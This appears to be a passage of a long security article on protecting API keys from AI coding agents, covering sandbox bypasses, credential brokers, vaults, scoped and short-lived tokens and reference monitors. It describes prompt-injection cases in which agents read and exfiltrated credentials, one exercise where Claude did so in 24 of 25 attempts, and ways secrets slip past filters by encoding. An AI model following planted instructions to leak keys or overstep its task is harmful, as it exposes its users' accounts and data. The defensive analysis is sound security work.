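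VPC mode gives customers more control over network access, but they have to configure the restrictions themselves. Gebala found that an interpreter with no route to the internet could still look up external domain names because the private network's DNS server forwarded the queries. When he added a DNS firewall, the external lookups failed. Sonrai Security also recommends restricting S3 access to the buckets a task needs.

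An allow-list can therefore work at several levels of detail. Rules based on IP addresses are the crudest because one address can serve many sites, and Sandlock calls them necessary but not sufficient. Rules based on domain names can distinguish between those sites, but not between accounts on the same site. Anthropic's fix for Cowork and the restriction to named storage areas in S3 also limit whose data a request can reach. These finer controls take more work because somebody has to write a rule for each service. For encrypted web traffic, the proxy usually also has to decrypt each request to see which account it uses.

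Even that wouldn't be enough for the triage agent. If its network rules allow GitHub in general, malicious code can upload the key to an attacker's repository using the attacker's own token. The maintainers could limit the agent to their own repository, but the agent posts public comments there, so malicious code could put the key in a comment and the attacker could read it without an account. The rules would also have to restrict what the agent can write in its comments.

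### Fixing the bugs

Some sandbox failures are ordinary bugs. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes two in Claude Code's network sandbox. The first caused a setting that should have blocked all outbound traffic to allow all of it. Anthropic fixed that bug on November 26, 2025. The second was a flaw in how the proxy read addresses, which let it approve connections to hosts the user hadn't allowed. Anthropic fixed that one on March 31, 2026, shortly before Aonan Guan reported it.

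Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes how planted text could also cause Claude Code to send data out through name lookups, because the agent ran certain network commands without asking. Anthropic received the report on May 26, 2025, and fixed the problem by June 6.

A leak is a design problem rather than a bug if the data would still have got out with the software following its own rules perfectly. The two network sandbox failures were bugs, because the rules would have kept the data in if the software had followed them. The Cowork leak was a design problem, because the software followed a rule that allowed access to Anthropic's API, and the data still got out.

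| Sandbox | What was open | What the researchers took | Bug or design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's code sandbox | Uploads to any Anthropic account | The user's latest chat | Design |
| Cowork | Uploads to any Anthropic account | A loan estimate and, in a second test, customer records | Design |
| AgentCore (BeyondTrust) | Name lookups | Sample files from S3 | Depends on which AWS description applies |
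| AgentCore (Unit 42) | Name lookups | A test string | Depends on which AWS description applies |
| AgentCore (Sonrai Security, before the fix) | The metadata service and command output | Temporary cloud credentials | Design |
| AgentCore (Sonrai Security, after the fix) | S3 storage in any account | The output of commands | Design |

The lookups are hard to classify because AWS changed its documentation. They violated its original promise of complete isolation, but were allowed once AWS rewrote the documentation to say that sandbox mode performs lookups. AWS then changed the behavior too. Customers who had planned around the original promise were exposed the whole time, however the lookups are classified.

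None of the demonstrations in the table took an environment variable. This is a gap in the evidence about these products, but it gives little reason to think a key stored in an environment variable would be safe in them. The code that read files from S3 or requested credentials from the metadata service could have read its own environment variables more easily and sent them out through the same channels. Other demonstrations, such as the one against Devin, did take environment variables.

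Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* quotes Ram Varadarajan, head of the security company Acalvio, who argued that the lesson of AgentCore was that perimeter controls can't contain agents that run code, not that AWS had shipped a bug. He is right about the S3 route, which is still open by design, but his claim goes a little too far because AWS closed the lookup route once it decided to.

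Fixing bugs is still worthwhile, and Anthropic's experience suggests where to look for them. The company reports that the standard isolation software in its products has been dependable, while the parts it built itself, including the proxy in Cowork, failed. But even a perfect sandbox only enforces the rules its operator wrote. If the operator puts the key inside and lets the agent write somewhere strangers can read, the sandbox doesn't protect the key.

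### Filters and refusals as a last check

If the key is inside the sandbox and the agent can send data out, the outgoing data could still be checked for the key. A scanner can look for strings that resemble keys, a redaction tool can replace known secrets with asterisks, and the model can refuse to send them. All of these depend on recognizing the key, and code that has the key can disguise it.

Scanners miss many keys even when nobody is hiding them. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested nine scanners on 194 credentials exposed in web applications. The best one, SecretSifter, found 77.8%, and another found only 20.6%. Some of the missed credentials were encoded in a form that didn't match the scanner's pattern, and others had lost the surrounding variable names that would have identified them. Tuning a scanner to raise fewer false alarms can also make it miss more secrets. In *A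 Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023), 75% of the alerts from GitHub's scanner were correct, the highest share of any tool, but it found just 6% of the secrets.

A harness can detect its own keys more reliably because it has their exact values. It can search all output for those values and catch every unchanged copy, even if a key has no recognizable pattern. But OpenHands also had the exact value of its GitHub token, and the token still leaked after the agent encoded it. In *Names Are Not Objects* (2026), none of the defenses tested, including a filter that inspected entire requests, changed the outcome for secrets that were encoded or split into parts.

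A longer list of known encodings wouldn't solve this. The code can rewrite the key in any reversible way before sending it, and the attacker then reverses the process to recover the key. The filter has to recognize the result of every method an attacker might choose, because the attacker needs only one that it misses. If the code encrypts the key, as in the LiteLLM attack, the output looks like random data to anyone without the decryption key, so the filter can't connect it to the stolen key. Blocking everything that looks random would also block compressed files, images and many of the identifiers that software uses, and an attacker could still disguise the data as ordinary text.

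An AWS filter on code going into the sandbox had the same weakness. Sood found that AgentCore rejected any request containing either of two fixed strings associated with the metadata service, and he bypassed the filter by writing the strings differently.

Filters are still useful against accidental leaks. When a skill prints a token that its developer forgot to remove, or an assistant lists its variables while looking for a setting, the key usually appears in its normal form, and a filter that searches for the key's exact text can remove it. Operators should keep filters for this purpose but not rely on them to stop someone trying to get around them.

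A model can judge a request's purpose as well as its text, so it can refuse to send a key even in a form that no filter would recognize. This doesn't stop a malicious package that sends the key itself. On a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, Anthropic reports a success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 of about 0.1% for single attempts, rising to 5% or 6% after 100 adaptive attempts. Claude Code's automatic approval system, which uses a model to check actions before they run, misses about 17% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its task. These are good results for a first line of defense, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success to steal the key.

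The results are worse when the request seems to come from the user. In a February 2026 security exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt and persuaded them to run it in Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with instructions to read a file of AWS credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic explained that its models and classifiers look for actions that conflict with what the user wants, and here the user had typed the instructions. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped the theft, by blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials file out of Claude's reach.

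## Keeping the key outside the agent's process

The triage agent has to get services to accept requests made with two keys, but it doesn't have to be able to read the keys. Anyone who can read a bearer credential can use it. An employee who asks the accounts department to pay an invoice uses the company's bank password without learning it, so she can't take it with her when she leaves.

Some cloud key management services already work this way for other kinds of keys, and can sign or decrypt data for a program without releasing the key. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) points out that such services assume the program making the request is trustworthy. An agent may be acting on a stranger's bug report, so the requests it can make also have to be limited.

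### Who has a copy of the key

| Arrangement | Who can read the key while the agent works | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variable | The harness, and its commands unless something blocks them | Software whose code the owner trusts |
| Fetched from a secrets manager at run time | The same programs, once the harness has fetched it | Replacing keys in one place and keeping them out of files |
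| Given to one child process | That process, and any program that can inspect it | A tool with a few fixed functions, in its own container |
| Removed before the agent starts | Nobody in the sandbox, if no copies remain | Downloads during setup |
| Credential broker | The broker | Services the agent needs throughout its work |

A secrets manager encrypts stored keys and controls who can fetch them, but it doesn't necessarily keep a key away from the agent. In Docker's agent program, for example, a user can supply a reference to an entry in the password manager 1Password instead of the key. The program looks up the reference and passes the key to a model provider or tool. The key no longer has to be stored in a shell start-up file, but it is in the program's memory after the lookup. If the agent's commands can use the same 1Password login, a malicious package could also use that login to fetch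 the key.

Ellipsis, which runs cloud agents, doesn't let customers read stored secrets back through its dashboard or API, but it puts those secrets into the sandbox as environment variables, where the agent's commands can read them. When Docker's sandbox product uses 1Password or AWS Secrets Manager, it fetches the key on the host computer and gives the sandbox only a placeholder. Whether a secrets manager protects a key from the agent therefore depends on which process fetches it.

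Giving a key to one child process works if the agent's other code can't inspect that process. GitHub puts the access token for its MCP server in an environment variable in a separate container, where none of the agent's commands run. On a laptop, an MCP server often shares a user account with the agent's shell, so a command could read the token through /proc. The key is also exposed if the child process runs untrusted code, such as the packages that the project's tests import.

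OpenAI's cloud version of Codex removes secrets before the agent starts, and E2B, which provides sandboxes for agents, does something similar with the password for downloading a repository. The agent can then edit the code but needs another credential to upload its changes. The agent can still get any copy that a setup script wrote to a file or that a program started during setup still has in memory. This method also can't protect the model API key, because something has to supply it every time the harness calls the model.

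### One request through a broker

Suppose the maintainers put the triage agent's harness and shell in one container and run a broker in another. The broker holds the model API key. A deployment guide from Anthropic recommends this pattern for Claude Code, which has a setting for the address of the model API. The maintainers set it to the broker's address. A request then goes through these steps:

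1. The harness sends the prompt to the broker without a key.
2. The broker checks the request against its rules, such as a list of permitted hosts.
3. The broker adds the key in a header and sends the request to Anthropic over an encrypted connection.
4. Anthropic's API accepts the key and returns the model's answer.
5. The broker logs the request and passes the answer to the harness.

The key never enters the agent's container. If a bug report gets the model to open the harness's environ file, as in Microsoft's attack, the file contains the broker's address but not the key. A malicious package that searches the container's variables, files and memory won't find the key either.

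Some programs won't start without a key. GitHub's command-line program, gh, checks for a token before it sends anything. Schmid (2026), in *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token*, describes how Google's managed agents set a dummy token to pass this check. A proxy outside the sandbox then intercepts the request to GitHub and replaces the dummy with the real token. Docker's *Credentials* describes the same method, with a placeholder such as "proxy-managed" in the environment variable. The placeholder is useless to a thief because GitHub doesn't recognize it.

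The check in the second step can be simple or strict. In an example from NVIDIA, a sandbox proxy let Claude Code read from GitHub's API but blocked its attempt to write a file there. Jin and colleagues' prototype broker also checks the path, the size of the request and the structure of its contents. It rejects requests that arrive with their own authorization header, so it would probably have stopped the upload from Cowork, which carried the attacker's key.

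### Making sure the broker can't be bypassed or misled

The broker has to run under a different user account, or in a different container or machine, so that the agent's code can't read the broker's memory or files. Jin and colleagues assume that the operating system keeps processes apart and that the attacker isn't root. Jobs on GitHub's own Linux runners can become root, so the agent has to run there in a container that doesn't give it root access to the runner.

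On a developer's laptop, the original copies of the keys also have to be out of the agent's reach. Infisical, which makes a secrets manager, has a local proxy that replaces placeholders with real keys. It also sandboxes the agent so it can't read the computer's keyring, the AWS and SSH folders, or the developer's Infisical login. With that login, the agent's code could bypass the proxy and fetch the keys from Infisical.

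The broker should also be the container's only connection to the outside. A service will usually refuse a request that bypasses the broker because it carries no key, but the agent's code could still send out files or use an attacker's key without the broker checking or logging anything. Proxy settings alone won't prevent this because programs can ignore them. Anthropic's guide describes a container with no network access, connected to the broker only through a local socket, which passes data between programs on the same machine.

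Pluto Security (2026) tested this condition in April 2026 from inside Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs agents for its customers. When its researchers bypassed the proxy settings, name lookups failed and direct connections to public addresses timed out. The cloud metadata service, which supplied credentials inside Amazon's AgentCore, didn't respond. The researchers had put only GitHub's API on the list of permitted hosts, but Anthropic had added six more, including the error-reporting service sentry.io.

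The broker must also send each key only to the host it is for. If it added the GitHub token to every outgoing request, planted text could direct the agent to an attacker's server, and the broker would send the token there. If GitHub's server redirected a request to another site, the broker would also have to drop the token before following the redirect.

Even the right host can expose the key, because some services include parts of a request in their replies. Jin and colleagues' broker therefore removes credentials from responses before returning them.

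Placeholders create a similar problem. Docker's custom secrets replace the placeholder wherever it appears in traffic to the chosen domain, which helps with services that expect the key in the body of a request. This would be dangerous on a site like GitHub, because if the agent wrote the placeholder in a comment, the broker would replace it with the real token and GitHub would publish it. If the agent can post text to a service, the broker should replace the placeholder only in the authentication header. Anthropic's settings for stored variables let customers choose whether the replacement happens in headers or in the body.

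### GitHub's separate containers

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs agents such as Copilot, Claude and Codex as jobs in GitHub Actions. GitHub's engineers wanted these agents to have no access to secrets, so they split each job across several containers on the runner.

| Container | What it does | Secrets it has |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Runs the harness and its commands | None, by design |
| API proxy | Forwards requests to the model | The model API key |
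| MCP gateway | Starts MCP servers and passes requests to them | Credentials for the MCP servers |
| MCP server | Provides functions such as reading an issue | The token for its own service |
| Firewall | Controls which sites the agent can reach | None needed |

The harness and the shell still share a container, but neither has a key that the other could read. This setup is simpler than the earlier one, in which the harness held the key and the maintainers had to check which process each tool ran in.

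GitHub's design also gives the agent no write permission. The agent can read issues, but when it tries to post a comment, the system saves the comment as a file. After the agent exits, fixed checks limit the number and type of changes and remove unwanted links and anything that looks like a secret. A second AI agent looks for leaks and malicious code. A separate job with write permission then posts whatever passes.

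This lets the triage agent write a comment without having a repository token that install scripts could also read. Like most such filters, the check for secrets can miss a disguised key, but the agent no longer has the model API key or a write token to disguise.

According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, many coding agents expect full access to the machine and stop working in an ordinary container. GitHub therefore makes the runner's files visible inside the container, most of them read-only, so the agent can use compilers and other programs installed on the runner. It covers selected paths with empty directories to hide their contents, and passes in only some environment variables, such as the user's name and the list of folders that contain programs.

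This system protects a secret in an environment variable better than one in a file. It withholds every variable that isn't explicitly included, but it hides a file only if someone has configured it to. The agent might therefore still find a token that an earlier step in the job wrote to an unusual place.

GitHub warns that the API proxy doesn't check which program in the agent's container is calling it, so a malicious package can send its own requests to the model without having the key. The design also relies on the firewall, the gateway, the container software and the kernel working correctly, and it isn't designed to stop covert channels.

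### Anthropic's vault and proxy

In the first version of Managed Agents, the harness, the credentials and the code that Claude wrote shared one container. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that a prompt injection "only had to convince Claude to read its own environment". An attacker who got the tokens this way could start new sessions without the original restrictions.

Anthropic considered limiting what each token could do. It decided this wasn't enough, because it would have to guess what Claude couldn't do with a limited token, and the guess would become less reliable as models improved. Instead, it moved the harness out of the container. The harness now sends a command to the sandbox and gets text back, as it does with any other tool.

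For MCP servers, customers store their credentials in a vault outside the sandbox. When Claude calls an MCP tool, the request and a token identifying the session go to a proxy. The proxy fetches the matching credential from the vault and calls the outside service. Anthropic says even the harness doesn't have these credentials.

The new design was also faster. In the old one, every session waited for its container to start, even if it never ran any code. The harness now starts a container only when a session needs one, which cut the median wait for the model's first output by about 60%.

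Anthropic later extended the vault to command-line programs, which usually look for their keys in environment variables. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, the variable in the sandbox holds a placeholder, and the real key is added at the edge of the network for domains the customer allows. If a customer replaces a key in the vault, running sessions use the new one on their next request, without a restart.

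The vault protects only what customers put in it. Pluto Security found that ordinary environment variables, mounted files and the system prompt were readable from the sandbox. By default, the service also gave agents full internet access and let them use every built-in tool without asking for approval. Pluto Security's conclusion that vault secrets never enter the sandbox is consistent with its tests but also relies on Anthropic's description of the design.

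Anthropic's Managed Agents isolates the harness and the session's log from malicious packages more strongly than GitHub's design does, because it keeps them on the other side of the boundary. In GitHub's agent container, a malicious package runs next to the harness and may be able to interfere with it, for example by changing its settings. However, GitHub's design does more to control what the agent publishes.

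### The repository token in Managed Agents

Anthropic's account of Managed Agents appears to contradict itself. It says tokens are never reachable from the sandbox, but also that Managed Agents uses each repository's access token to download the code and then "wire it into the local git remote".

A git remote is the address of a repository's copy on a server. Git, the version-control program, stores this address in a configuration file in the project's folder, and it can include a password or token. If Anthropic put the token there, any program in the sandbox could read it. E2B warns of this risk in its own sandboxes. By default, it removes the credential after the download, and the option to keep the credential has "dangerously" in its name.

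Outside reviews don't settle the question. In *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, hi120ki repeats that the token is embedded in the remote, but then concludes that the file system contains no tokens. If the first statement is literally true, the second is false, and the review doesn't describe a test of either. Pluto Security didn't test a git remote. Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub* says that customers can replace the token during a session and that the API doesn't return it, but doesn't say where the token is kept.

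According to a developer reference called *Managed Agents*, Anthropic never puts the token in the container. Git's requests go to a proxy on Anthropic's side, which adds the token after the requests leave the sandbox. The reference appears to be a copy of Anthropic's guidance distributed in another developer's software package, so it's weaker evidence than an official page.

Anthropic officially describes this method for a related product, Claude Code's cloud sessions. Git gets a limited credential inside the virtual machine, and a proxy checks it and swaps it for the user's real GitHub token. If Managed Agents works the same way, the remote contains only the proxy's address or a stand-in credential, and both of Anthropic's statements can be true.

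This is the most likely explanation, but the available evidence doesn't prove it. The engineering post could instead describe an earlier version that put the token in the remote. A customer could check by attaching a test repository with a disposable token and looking for that token in the repository's configuration.

If the sandbox contains a stand-in, an attacker could read it, so its safety depends on where it works. Pluto Security found a stand-in credential for the proxy that handles outgoing traffic in the sandbox's environment variables, where every process could read it. The proxy rejected the credential when the researchers tried to use it from a different container.

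### A test of CapSeal

CapSeal, the prototype by Jin and colleagues, handles both web requests and SSH logins. For SSH, the broker checks that the remote machine has the expected identity, runs an approved command there, and returns the output to the agent. It doesn't give the agent the key or sign logins on the agent's behalf.

The researchers compared CapSeal with two set-ups that gave the agent its secrets directly. They used one set of prompts to try to get the agent to reveal the secret, another to try to get it to use the secret for something outside its task, and a third to make legitimate requests.

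| Measure | Two set-ups with direct access | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| API key leaked (web requests) | 1.000 in both | 0.000 |
| SSH key leaked | 0.000 in both | 0.000 |
| Unauthorized use, web or SSH | 0.000 in both | 0.000 |
| Legitimate requests completed | 1.000 in both | 1.000 |

The result for API keys is expected from the design, since a program can't print a key it doesn't have. It confirms that the prototype didn't accidentally return the key, for instance in an error message. But the trials used fixed prompts and scripts, so the 100% leak rate isn't an estimate of how often real agents leak their keys.

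The other security results provide little evidence about CapSeal, because the set-ups with direct access didn't leak an SSH key or make an unauthorized request either. Jin and colleagues built detailed rules to prevent misuse, but this test doesn't show whether the rules work. Even for the set-ups with no rules, the results are statistically consistent with a true misuse rate of up to 3.7%.

The broker added very little delay. Over 500 measured requests to a local web server, the median time rose from 0.160 to 0.309 milliseconds. For SSH, it rose by 0.208 milliseconds. A call to a model often takes seconds, so nobody would notice the difference. A broker on another machine would add more delay, because each request would make an extra trip across the network.

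### Corvic's test of its own vault

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested Corvic Security Vault, a product sold by their employer, Corvic. On September 27, 2026, they ran code inside the product's sandbox and tried to find the credentials of two connectors, one for GitHub and one for FRED, an economic data service.

All 16 probes had the expected security result. The sandbox had 20 environment variables, and none contained anything that looked like a key. Code could open its own process's environ file, but the file held no secrets either. Twelve common locations for credential files were empty, and the cloud metadata addresses didn't respond.

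The researchers also checked that the broker added the key for the right host and no other. A request to GitHub succeeded as an authenticated user, even though the code that sent it had no token. Requests to "echo" services, which return whatever they receive, came back without a credential. OpenAI's API rejected a request because it had no key. The GitHub request matters because a broker that never added a key would have passed the other checks.

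The FRED connector failed because Corvic's vault was set to send the key in a header, but FRED expects it in the web address. FRED replied that the key was missing. No key leaked to an unauthorized site, but the agent couldn't get its data. Because no FRED request succeeded, the echo tests in that half of the study can't show whether the broker withheld the key from other sites or wasn't adding it at all. The GitHub half doesn't have this weakness.

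Kenney and colleagues describe the study as small and not a certification. They didn't test redirects, a permitted site that an attacker had taken over, or attacks that change where a host name leads. These would be among the best ways to trick a broker into sending a key to the wrong place. They searched for keys in known formats, so they could have missed one in an unusual format.

The argument for brokers therefore depends more on their design than on these measurements. Code can't read a key that isn't in its process, its files or anything else it can open. The two studies found no accidental copies in the places they looked, but neither tested a broker against a skilled attacker who could keep trying.

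### Tools that stop working

Some programs don't work properly with a broker because it changes how they reach the network. According to Anthropic's guide, Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs, ignores proxy settings in its built-in fetch function unless the user turns on proxy support. Bun, another JavaScript tool, is included in Anthropic's cloud sessions but has known problems downloading packages through the proxy.

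The GitHub proxy in those sessions also rejects GraphQL, one of GitHub's two main interfaces for programs. The standard commands for issues and pull requests fail because they use GraphQL. Claude has to use the older REST interface or its built-in GitHub tools instead, and it can't use features that exist only in GraphQL.

A script that reads the GitHub token from its environment gets the placeholder. This works if the script sends the token to GitHub through the proxy, but not if the script needs the real characters. For example, some services never receive the key, only a signature that the program computes with it for each request. A placeholder would produce the wrong signature, so the broker would have to sign the request itself, which requires code written for that service. Database passwords can be difficult too, because many databases don't use web requests.

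Users often respond to these failures by giving the sandbox a real key. Anthropic lets them set their own GitHub token as an ordinary environment variable in a cloud session, but the GraphQL commands still fail because the proxy rejects them.

### Opening encrypted traffic

Most online services accept only encrypted connections. A broker that forwards this traffic without decrypting it can't read the headers, so it can't add a key to them. The harness can avoid this by sending model requests to the broker unencrypted, but most other programs encrypt a request before it leaves their process.

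The broker therefore has to decrypt each request, add the key and encrypt the request again. To do this, it answers in place of the real site, using its own certificate. Programs normally reject such a certificate, since an attacker could spy on them the same way, so the operator has to add the broker's certificate authority, which issues these certificates, to the sandbox's list of trusted authorities. On a Mac, Infisical's tool adds its authority to the user's login keychain and asks for the password the first time.

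Whoever runs the broker can then read everything the agent sends through it. Pluto Security notes that Anthropic can see the full contents of requests from Managed Agents, including any token a customer has written into a header. A company that runs its own broker keeps this access to itself, but has to protect the certificate authority's private key, because anyone who stole it could impersonate other sites to programs that trust the authority.

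Anthropic's guide offers custom tools as an alternative. The agent might call a tool named "post comment", and a service outside the sandbox would make the authenticated request. This avoids intercepting encrypted traffic and limits the agent to what the tool allows. But a developer has to write and maintain a tool for each task, and existing programs such as gh can't use these tools without changes. Custom tools are probably the better choice for the triage agent, which needs only a few GitHub functions. An agent that uses dozens of command-line programs is easier to run with a proxy.

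### Set-up for each service

A broker takes more configuration than an environment variable, which needs only a name and a value. Somebody has to specify which hosts get the key, which header carries it and whether the header needs a prefix. Corvic's broken connector shows that even the people who make the product can easily get one of these settings wrong.

Anthropic's cloud sessions have further restrictions. If two secrets have overlapping but not identical lists of hosts, the proxy sends only one of them, without a warning in the list. The service receiving the secret has to accept connections from the internet, because the requests come from Anthropic's network. The proxy doesn't add these secrets to requests to the main public package registries or to requests made by setup scripts, so a project that downloads private packages from npm needs another way to supply its credentials.

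A shared broker needs to track which user each key belongs to. In Managed Agents, anyone with API access to a workspace can start a session with any credential stored there. hi120ki points out that an employee could use this to read a colleague's private documents, and has published an interface that lets users register only their own credentials.

### Protecting the broker

A broker puts many keys in one place, which makes it a valuable target. Kenney and colleagues cite a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In June 2024, the company disclosed that someone had gained unauthorized access to secrets its users had stored. It advised them to replace their keys, though the disclosure doesn't establish that the intruder took every one.

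The broker's software can also be malicious. Anthropic's guide lists LiteLLM among four existing programs that people can use as a proxy. A broker that installed one of the malicious LiteLLM versions in March 2026 could have given the attackers every key it held, even if the agent's own container was clean. The broker's operators therefore have to pin its packages and control its outgoing connections too. This is easier for a broker than for the triage agent, because a broker doesn't have to install a project's dependencies, run its tests or follow instructions in a bug report.

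## What an attacker can still do when the agent cannot read the key

An attacker can still do damage with a key that the broker keeps secret, because the broker carries out any request its rules allow. If a stranger's bug report misleads the triage agent, the agent can't reveal the repository token, but it can send the broker requests that use the token.

### The confused deputy

Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* gave this problem its name. It describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler kept usage statistics in a protected system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user wasn't allowed to write to that file,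 but the compiler was, and it overwrote the billing records.

According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the operators, and couldn't specify to the operating system which one it was using. A check for the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a way for programs to switch between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

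Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. With capabilities, the user would have had to give the compiler one for the output file. He had none for the billing file, so he could not have sent the output there. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities are fundamentally different from ordinary access control.

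Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities for AI agents too. Tymshare's programmers knew which of the compiler's writes were for the user and which were for the operators, but a language model can't reliably tell its operator's instructions from a stranger's. Software outside the model therefore has to assign the capability. When a bug report starts a run, for example, the workflow could give the triage agent permission to post one comment on that report. Planted text could then change the comment's content, but couldn't make the agent write to another report or to the project's code.

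### What the broker improves

If the broker's token can change code as well as post comments, a misled agent can ask the broker to delete a branch (a separate line of work in the repository), and GitHub will delete it unless the repository's settings protect it. If the maintainers used a personal access token that also covers their private repositories, the agent could fetch private source code through the broker and paste it into a public comment. A malicious package in the agent's container could send the same requests itself, without misleading the model.

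Even so, the attacker is worse off than if he had the token. Datadog's *Coordinated Github Api Enumeration And Access Token Abuse* (2026) describes campaigns in which attackers used compromised GitHub tokens and, in some cases, appear to have copied private repositories. They could work from their own machines for as long as the tokens were valid. With a broker, the attacker must send every request through the agent's sandbox, and he loses access when the session ends. The broker also logs each request, so the maintainers can see what he did.

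The log doesn't undo what the attacker did, though, and any code he published stays public. The attacker can also keep his access if the broker's key lets him create another key, invite a collaborator or change a workflow file.

Kenney and colleagues scored several threats before and after adding their vault, multiplying likelihood by impact for a maximum of 25. The score fell from 20 to 4 for finding a key in the agent's environment, from 25 to 12 for indirect prompt injection, and only from 20 to 15 for a connector with too many permissions. These scores are the vendor's own judgments, not measurements, but the relative sizes of the reductions make sense because moving a key into a vault doesn't remove its permissions.

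### Narrow scope

A key's scope is the set of actions it permits. Narrowing the scope limits what a thief can do with a copy of the key, and what a misled agent can do when it can only use the key through a broker.

Real keys often permit far more than their owners need. For *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched about 10 million websites for working keys that the owners had exposed by mistake. The 119 GitHub tokens they found let anyone holding them read and change the code in 9,720 repositories, 4,270 of them private. One token covered 3,496 repositories, and 13 gave administrative control of entire organizations.

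Owners may also be wrong about a key's scope. One of these tokens belonged to a developer of radio-transmitter firmware that many manufacturers use in drones and toys. The developer first told the researchers that the token could only read public repositories, but then checked and found that it had full access.

The triage agent needs a token that can write to bug reports in one repository, with no access to the code. Microsoft also recommends a separate key for each workflow and environment. If one leaks, the maintainers can revoke it without breaking other jobs, and they know which workflow to investigate.

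A key's owners can restrict its permissions only as finely as the service allows. GitHub's permission for posting comments also lets the holder edit bug reports, and editing a bug report was a step in one of RyotaK's attacks on Claude Code's GitHub Action. Maintainers who want narrower limits need the broker to enforce them.

### OpenAI's restricted environment key

If a key's scope is narrow enough, it may not matter much that the agent can read it. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* describes a service in public beta that runs the harness on OpenAI's servers and lets customers supply the machine where the agent's commands run. A program on that machine, the executor, connects to OpenAI, receives commands and returns their results.

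The executor needs a key to connect, and OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes* warns that code the agent writes can read it. Customers therefore create a separate environment key that can only connect environments, with all other permissions set to "None". They keep their application key, which can start sessions and call models, outside the sandbox. A malicious package that steals the environment key can't use it to run up model charges.

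An attacker who steals the environment key and the session's environment ID, which is also in the sandbox, might try to connect their own machine in place of the real one. If that worked, they would see the agent's commands and could return false results. But each session has its own ID, so they would need a new one for the next session.

This design works because the harness, which calls the model, is outside the sandbox. It doesn't protect keys for other services, such as GitHub, so those keys still belong in a broker.

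### How quickly thieves use leaked keys

Another way to limit a key is to make it expire soon, but several tests suggest that attackers with automated tools can use a key within minutes.

Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024) reports a test in which the company Clutch Security left AWS keys on public sites. Attackers used the keys on GitHub and Docker Hub within minutes, those on PyPI and Pastebin within hours, and those on GitLab, Stack Overflow and Reddit after one to five days. Nobody used the keys on npm.

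Codatus, which is developing a product to detect private repositories becoming public, put AWS keys in 75 private GitHub repositories and made the repositories public for between one minute and 12 hours (*Who's watching private repos turn public?*, 2026). The first use came after six minutes. Of the 139 uses by outsiders, 126 came from a single operation that only checked whether the keys worked. Only five uses listed what was in the account. When a researcher posted AWS keys on GitHub for SANS Internet Storm Center, almost all the attempts to use them came from one company.

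The first person to try a leaked key may therefore be a security researcher, but some of the people who try leaked keys are criminals. TechRadar's *Exposed AWS credentials stolen within minutes by Github hackers* describes a campaign, found by Unit 42, in which attackers took keys within five minutes of their exposure and used them to mine cryptocurrency. The attackers set up at least 474 miners in about a week.

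An attacker who targets the triage agent can be even faster, because he doesn't have to search public sites. His package can send the key straight to his server, where a program can use it immediately. Akamai describes a worm, active in May 2026, that took tokens from the memory of a GitHub runner and exchanged them for credentials to publish npm packages. An automated attack can use a token before it expires, because the token has to stay valid long enough for the agent to finish its job.

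### What a short lifetime limits

A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a key, though it doesn't prevent the theft. The thief who took METR's model API key spent about $600,000 in three weeks, an average of roughly $1,200 an hour. If the key had expired after an hour, the thief would have needed to steal another one to continue. A thief who knew the key would expire soon might spend faster, so it should have a spending limit too.

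Expiry also makes old copies of a key harmless, such as those in logs, transcripts and build caches. This matters because owners often leave exposed keys active for years. According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), nearly 70% of the secrets the company had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2025, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026. The company also found 28.6 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before. About 1.3 million of them were for AI services, up 81%.

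These figures come from GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding secrets and can retest only the types of key it knows how to check. But the academic study by Demir and colleagues also found that leaked keys can keep working for a long time. The working keys it found had been public for an average of 12 months, and some for the full five years it examined. Both studies leave out keys that owners revoked before the first check, so the typical leaked key probably doesn't last as long as these figures suggest.

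Short-lived credentials are good protection against forgotten copies and thieves who are slow to use what they steal, but not against an attacker whose code is already running on the machine.

### Binding a key to one client

A service can also bind a key to one client, so a copy doesn't work anywhere else. For example, it can require the client to sign each request with a private key stored in secure hardware. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes giving each task a token bound to the agent's runtime and to the person or system that requested the work. The agent's software exchanges this token for short-lived credentials that each cover one resource and action.

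Binding protects a key from copying, much as a broker does, but a malicious package can still misuse the key by sending requests through the legitimate client. Binding also fails if the package can copy the private key that the client signs with.

If a service doesn't support binding, Microsoft suggests alerts for requests from new network addresses, sudden increases in traffic, and calls to functions the workflow has never used. These alerts come after the first misuse, but they could have shortened a theft like METR's.

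### Checking each action outside the model

Preventing misuse requires checking the agent's requests before they run. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends treating the model as untrusted and having a separate component, a reference monitor, allow or refuse every action. The agent must not be able to bypass the monitor, and nothing the agent reads may expand its permissions.

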